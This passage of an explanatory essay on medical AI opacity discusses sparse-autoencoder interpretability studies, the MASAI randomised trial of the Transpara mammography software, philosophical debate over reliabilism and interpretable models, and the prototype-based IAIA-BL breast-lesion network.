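Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to networks that turn medical images into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. With only ten features, they recovered up to 87.8% of the networks' performance on those tasks. The rest of the performance depended on information those features left out, which could easily include information about a rare disease.

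Naming the features is harder. *MedSAE* (2025) studied MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with text, and used another AI model, MedGemma, to describe each feature. The best description, with a detection accuracy of 0.82, was "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema" (fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin). These are three different findings, so even this feature does not look like a single concept. The researchers consider review by medical experts necessary and do not know whether the features would generalize to other hospitals or other kinds of model.

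Some evidence suggests that features can carry over to new data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that features learned from one collection of medical texts remained useful on five others. But it studied models that search for relevant documents, a simpler job than advising on treatment.

*PSF-Med* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of changing advice. It examines why rewording a question can reverse the answer of MedGemma, a model that reads images and text. The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma. They applied it to layer 17, where the network's activity best predicted which answers would flip. About 77 features were active for each word or part of a word, and together they explained all but 0.54% of the variation in that layer's activity.

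That figure measures how well the features reconstruct one layer, not how much of the answer they explain. Other layers also contribute to the answer. To show whether a feature caused an answer to flip, researchers would have to change it and run the model again, as with a bright area on a heatmap. A doctor would also struggle to interpret 77 features for every word, even if each had a reliable name.

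Penda could not use any of these methods on GPT-4o, because they require access to the network's internal activity, which OpenAI does not provide. AI Consult can work with other language models, so Penda could switch to one with public parameters and run its own copy. Researchers could then look for features inside it, though they would still have to show that those features explained its advice. The model would also change only when Penda chose to change it. Penda would have to check that it was as accurate and as fast as GPT-4o.

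## Two breast-screening systems: one tested in a trial, one built to be followed

Penda could not inspect GPT-4o's internal workings, so a randomised trial was the best way to find out whether AI Consult helped patients. Swedish researchers ran a much larger randomised trial of Transpara, a commercial neural network that reads mammograms. A group based mainly at Duke University instead built a mammography network whose steps a radiologist can follow. Philosophers disagree about which approach is the better response to opacity, and the two systems provide evidence on some of their claims.

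### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether the AI system Transpara could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to screening with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). After excluding 19 women, they compared 53,043 in the AI group with 52,872 in the control group.

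Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first looked at the images without these marks, then switched them on. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except 306 who had no score.

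| Score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists saw the score from the start. The researchers hoped it would bias them usefully, making them less likely to recall women with low scores and less likely to dismiss suspicious spots in women with high ones. The trial therefore tested the software together with a set of working rules. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

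The last two rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

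| | With Transpara | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with Transpara found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause harm, but the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless.

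The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher in exchange for less work. The result met that standard, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction achieved by AI. An expert panel describes the same figure as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

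The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises with every cancer that screening finds, whether or not finding it helps the patient. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, bringing the totals to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, so most of the 65 extra cancers are probably ones that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or ones that would never have troubled the patient. Finding the first kind early could save lives, while finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. If the AI group has fewer cancers in later rounds, early detection will be the better explanation.

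### London's comparison with drugs

Transpara is opaque in three ways. It is a deep neural network, so its rule would be hard to understand even with full access. Hernström and colleagues state that its source code cannot be shared because Transpara is a commercial product. Its marks show radiologists where to look, but not what the network responded to.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that opacity of this kind need not stop doctors from using a model. As Grote summarises it, medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why. Knowledge of the body is so incomplete that causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading, especially since the model has learned only associations. Doctors should therefore judge a model as they judge other treatments, preferably by a randomised trial. This view is a form of reliabilism, which holds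 that people may trust a model because it has been shown to work, even if no one understands it.

Doctors already use many treatments whose mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper that lists paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and many antidepressants as examples. Evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach to judging treatments, ranks trials above reasoning about mechanisms, because a plausible mechanism is only indirect evidence that a treatment helps. In a large trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in their results probably comes from the treatment.

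London also warns that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk. In MASAI, a hospital that refused Transpara because nobody could explain it would have found fewer cancers at screening. Grote praises London for asking about patients' health and not just accuracy on test data. By that standard, MASAI is stronger evidence than a test on stored images, but it counted cancers and did not measure whether women lived longer or better.

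### Would the result hold in another hospital?

Grote objects that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. For example, the Scottish mammography upgrade changed one system's recall rate within a single screening programme.

All the readings in MASAI took place at one centre, using images from one model of X-ray machine. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and even without AI they recalled only 1.9% of women. A British service with less experienced readers or a different machine could get a different result.

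The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Version 2.1 was no better at picking out women who later had an interval cancer (44.5% against 45.0%). It may well work better in practice, but MASAI did not test it, and a drug company cannot change a drug's formula and rely on the old trial.

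Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run updated versions of the software on them. This can show whether the new scores rank the cancers better, but not how radiologists would respond to those scores. They also say that hospitals would need to monitor the software's performance.

Results from elsewhere suggest that the benefit can transfer, though its size may differ. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which detection rose 42%, from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but radiologists' workload did not fall. Its comparison group came from an earlier period, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found increases of only 4% to 5%, perhaps because they used different software and introduced it at a different stage of the reading.

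Blackman and Veerapen reply to Grote with their argument for transparent development, and add that an explanation can sound sensible even when the prediction is wrong. They also suggest that a doctor can compare a patient's age and other characteristics with those of the people in the training data, much as she would with a drug trial. This comparison would catch some problems but would not have caught the Scottish one, because something other than the women had changed.

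### What an average leaves out

A trial measures the average effect on a group, and Grote points out that good overall performance does not guarantee a correct answer for any one patient. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project shows how serious the difference can be. Suppose a hypothetical trial assigns 10,000 pneumonia patients to ordinary care and 10,000 to care guided by a model that has learned the rule.

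| Patients in each group | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 without asthma | 950 | 855 |
| 500 with asthma | 25 | 75 |
| All 10,000 | 975 | 930 |

The model saves 45 lives overall but triples the deaths among patients with asthma. The researchers could discover the increase by analysing those patients separately, if they thought to, but only after 50 extra people had died. A doctor who could read the rule might have found the problem before the trial began. London responds to the asthma case by calling for thorough testing and a precise statement of what the model is for, rather than a simpler model. Such a statement could exclude patients with asthma, but only if somebody already knew they were at risk.

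MASAI may also contain an example of this kind of weakness. Radiologists using Transpara found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, but even a trial of 100,000 women has too few cases of one type of cancer to rule out such a weakness.

A risk score gives a doctor more information than the overall average. Of the first 490 women whom Transpara placed in its extra-high category, roughly the top 1%, 136 (28%) had cancer. That is about 1,400 times the rate among women with scores of 1 to 7. The radiologist must still decide whether each woman in the category is likely to be one of the 28%.

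Reliabilists can reply that drug trials leave the same gap, and that doctors prescribe drugs anyway. An explanation may not fill the gap either, since the heatmap experiments produced little evidence that doctors could use heatmaps to recognise wrong advice. The reliabilists' reply works for uncertainty that nobody can reduce, but it is weaker where there is a particular fault that could be found, like the asthma rule.

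### Did the radiologists simply obey?

Grote's third complaint is that London's approach leaves the clinician with little to do except defer to the model. Blackman and Veerapen think many critics wrongly assume that a hospital will use an opaque model as the only basis for a decision. The radiologists in MASAI did not rely on the model alone. They had instructions to recall every woman in the extra-high category, Transpara's strongest warning, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Transpara put 655 women in that category over the whole trial, and the radiologists overruled it in about 400 cases, recalling only 38.9% of the women.

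They could do this because they had the same images as the software and years of practice reading such images. The complaint is stronger for the kidney alert, because a ward doctor cannot check it in this way.

Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores did not cause harmful automation bias. But a radiologist who trusted a score of 2 might overlook a cancer, and the false-positive rate would not reveal that mistake. The later result on interval cancers is more reassuring, because missed cancers would tend to appear as interval cancers. The researchers also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software if studies keep showing that it is safe.

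### Reliability without understanding

There may be reasons to trust an opaque model other than one successful trial. In 2021 the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed four conditions for such trust, under the name computational reliabilism. Grote lists them without much detail. The table applies them to Transpara.

| Condition | Evidence in Transpara's favour | Remaining doubt |
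|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation: the program does the intended calculation and its results are right | The MASAI results | Outsiders cannot check the code |
| Robustness: the results survive changes in conditions | Training images from several makes of machine | MASAI used one make |
| A history of successful and unsuccessful use | Favourable studies in more than one country | Older detection software raised false alarms and costs |
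| Expert knowledge | Radiologists made every final decision | Most of them were highly experienced |

Hospitals adopted an earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas before anyone had comparable trial evidence. Lång and colleagues describe how this software spread through screening services, increased false positives and did not find more invasive cancers.

Grote calls computational reliabilism a promising research programme but too vague to use. It gives no number of hospitals, machines or years that would satisfy each condition. He also criticises its definition of reliability, which counts a model as reliable if it is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If a hospital's old model is right 55% of the time, a replacement that is right 57% of the time might count as reliable.

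Durán (2026) gives a fuller version in *Beyond Transparency*. A person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from technical performance, the scientific practices around the system, and the social processes through which people come to regard it as reliable. The chapter's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUROC was 0.954 and fell to chance when they shuffled the labels, so the network seemed technically sound. Durán still considers it unreliable, because predictive accuracy alone does not give a classification scientific value.

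Being right most of the time is a poor standard for screening. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time and would never find a tumour. A usable version of reliabilism has to specify which errors matter and how many are acceptable, as MASAI did when it set its 20% limit. This requirement answers critics who think reliabilism means trusting any model with a high score.

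Another proposal keeps London's emphasis on testing but compares models to stethoscopes rather than drugs. A drug acts on the patient directly, while a model is a device that people design to help a clinician with a particular job. On this view, regulators should ask how the developers built the model, from the choice of problem and data to the final settings, and why those choices suit its intended use. The FDA took a step in this direction in 2019, when it called for "good machine learning practices" in a discussion paper but left them largely undefined.

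Some of these choices are value judgements. In MASAI, a mammogram got a second reading if it scored 10 but not if it scored 9. A lower cut-off would have taken more of the radiologists' time and might have caught more cancers. Facts about the network can't determine where the cut-off should be, so the people who chose it should give their reasons.

A regulator could demand this information without anyone having to understand the network's parameters. For Epic's first sepsis model, it would have shown that the labels came from billing codes. It would be less likely to reveal a shortcut that the developers had missed, as happened with the Covid-19 detectors trained on images from the Valencia region.

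### A network that compares lesions with examples

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built so that people could follow its reasoning. It is used after screening, once a mass has been found, to help decide whether the patient needs a biopsy. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so a prediction of "benign" would rarely change their minds without reasons they can check.

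Radiologists look closely at the edge of a mass, called its margin. A sharp, smooth margin suggests that the mass is benign, while thin lines radiating from the mass, called spicules, suggest cancer. IAIA-BL first classifies the margin, then uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer.

An ordinary image network turns the picture into a 14 by 14 grid, with 512 numbers describing each cell. The next part is what makes the network different. It stores a set of prototypes, each also made of 512 numbers and each corresponding to a small patch of a training image, such as a typical group of spicules. It compares every prototype with every cell by calculating

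s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where d is the squared distance between the two sets of numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity s is large when the cell and the prototype nearly match. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 9 scores 0.1.

For each prototype, the network averages the scores of the few best-matching cells. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin, and a weighted sum of the margin scores gives the score for cancer. A radiologist can look at the patch of the new image, the training patch it resembled and how much the resemblance added to the result. She can reject the prediction if the two patches look nothing alike.

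### How 30 marked images changed what it learned

The researchers first took an existing network of this type, which had worked well on photographs of birds, and trained it on mammograms. It scored well on held-back images, but its prototypes responded to parts of the picture that had nothing to do with the margin. Like the Covid-19 detectors, it relied on shortcuts. The interpretable design did not prevent this, but it let the researchers see the problem.

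More data would have been the usual remedy, but the group had only 1,136 images from 484 patients. Instead, a radiologist marked the important parts of the margin on 30 of them. During training, the learning algorithm added a penalty whenever a prototype responded outside the marked area or to an image of the wrong margin type. In simplified form, it minimised

error on the labels + λ × (response in the wrong place or to the wrong type)

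where λ determines how much the penalty counts. Images without detailed markings still contributed through their labels. Barnett and colleagues report that the markings improved both the network's accuracy and its explanations. The final network was more likely than Grad-CAM heatmaps to highlight the lesion and less likely to highlight healthy tissue around it.

This method is a practical way to supply the medical knowledge that the pneumonia networks lacked, since it needed detailed markings on under 3% of the images. But it works only where radiologists already know what to mark, and Grote doubts that it would extend easily to diseases whose signs are poorly understood.

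### Does an interpretable network lose accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, who helped to develop IAIA-BL, denies that people must usually give up accuracy for a model they can understand. According to Grote, she argues that better data and a more careful choice of inputs can close much of the gap in accuracy. The additive model for pneumonia supports her, since it did at least as well as models that nobody could understand.

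Images are harder for simple models because pixels don't correspond to named medical features. Grote notes that the studies in which AI first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to replace a deep network for this task. He therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, which uses only simple models, from moderate interpretability, which combines a deep network with parts that people can follow. Rudin's own example, IAIA-BL, is moderately interpretable and still depends on deep learning.

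The evidence on the network's accuracy is mixed. Barnett and colleagues found that it classified margins no less accurately than an ordinary network trained on the same images, so Grote's claim that its performance against unconstrained networks is unclear does not hold for margins. For predicting cancer, Grote reports an AUROC of 0.91 for radiologists and about seven points lower, or roughly 0.84, for the network.

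The two results are compatible. A network can recognise margins as well as an opaque one and still predict cancer less well than radiologists, who may use evidence beyond the margin. An opaque network trained on only 1,136 images might also have done worse than the radiologists. The seven-point gap therefore does not show how much accuracy is lost by making a network interpretable.

Other designs try to keep most of the accuracy of deep learning. BagNets score many small patches of an image separately and add up the results, so a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Grote reports that BagNets came close to the best networks on a standard test using everyday photographs. Developers can also train a small network to imitate a large one. It is doubtful that this would help people understand the large one, because the pneumonia group could not interpret a network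 with only about 600 parameters.

Grote also questions whether the accuracy people would give up is real. He cites a review by Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina, which found that the best medical-imaging models on one set of test images gave noisy results on another, so some of their lead may come from fitting the first set. He prefers a model that performs consistently across hospitals to one that does very well in some and fails badly in others.

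Few hospitals would dispute this preference, but it assumes that the interpretable model performs more consistently. IAIA-BL's reliance on margins is a reason to expect that, but no one has yet tested it widely. So far, Transpara, the opaque system, has stronger evidence of benefit. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match opaque ones on complex tasks, so hospitals probably have to decide task by task.

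### Built in or added afterwards?

Rudin's argument depends on distinguishing an explanation that is part of the model from one that a second method adds later. Grote finds this distinction blurry. He asks where a model ends, and whether it matters for faithfulness that a map of important areas sits inside the network's last layers rather than on top of them.

One way to distinguish an explanation added afterwards from one built into the model is to remove it and check whether the model can still make its prediction. Deleting a Grad-CAM heatmap leaves the diagnosis unchanged, because the network never used the map. IAIA-BL can't make a prediction without its similarity scores, because it uses the image only through them. This dependence rules out the worst failure of heatmaps, which is to stay the same when the network's weights are random.

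IAIA-BL's explanation is part of its calculation, but it is still incomplete. The 512 numbers for each cell come from a deep network that is as hard to interpret as any other. IAIA-BL may match a patch to a spiculated prototype because the two have similar brightness or image grain, rather than because both show spiculation. The radiologist sees two patches and a high score, and has to guess what the patches have in common. The markings keep the network focused on the right area but don't determine which features it responds to there.

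To compare IAIA-BL with heatmaps, the researchers averaged the maps from all the prototypes of the correct class into one image, which they call a dramatic simplification of the full explanation. A radiologist who saw only that image would have something very like a heatmap.

Outsiders cannot apply the test to Transpara because its code is secret. They cannot tell whether its marks are a step towards the overall score or a separate output. Hybrid models seem better evidence for a difference of degree between interpretable and opaque models than for the difference in kind that Grote infers from them, since IAIA-BL is easy to follow in its last two steps but opaque in the earlier ones.

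### What a direct comparison would need

These studies cannot show which approach is better for patients. Transpara reads whole mammograms from women who mostly have no cancer, while IAIA-BL assesses masses that someone has already found. Transpara's developers also had more than 200,000 examinations, while IAIA-BL's had 1,136 images. A hospital could use both, one to find a mass and the other to help decide on a biopsy.

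For a fair comparison, developers would train the same basic network with and without prototypes, using the same task and training images, then test both versions at hospitals with other machines and patients. This would measure how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes and check the claim that interpretable models transfer better. To find out whether they are also easier to correct, the developers could plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a mark that appears mostly on images of cancers, and give the two networks to separate teams to audit. Grote lists better control by developers among the benefits that still need evidence.

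The next step would be to test the explanations with radiologists. If one group used the opaque network and another used IAIA-BL, a difference in their results could come from the predictions or from the explanations. All the groups should therefore see the same predictions, some of them wrong, with one group given no explanation, another a heatmap and a third a set of prototypes. The researchers would measure how often each group accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and how long each case took. Time matters because a prototype that takes a minute to study may be practical for a biopsy decision but not for a large batch of screening mammograms.

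Only a trial could then show whether patients benefit, and it would have to be very large. If screening with one system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and screening with the other found 5.8, a trial would need about 264,000 women in each group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly five times as many as MASAI had. A trial of biopsy decisions could be much smaller, because cancer is far more common among women with a suspicious mass. Its main outcomes would be how many women had a biopsy that found nothing harmful and how many had a cancer that doctors decided not to biopsy.
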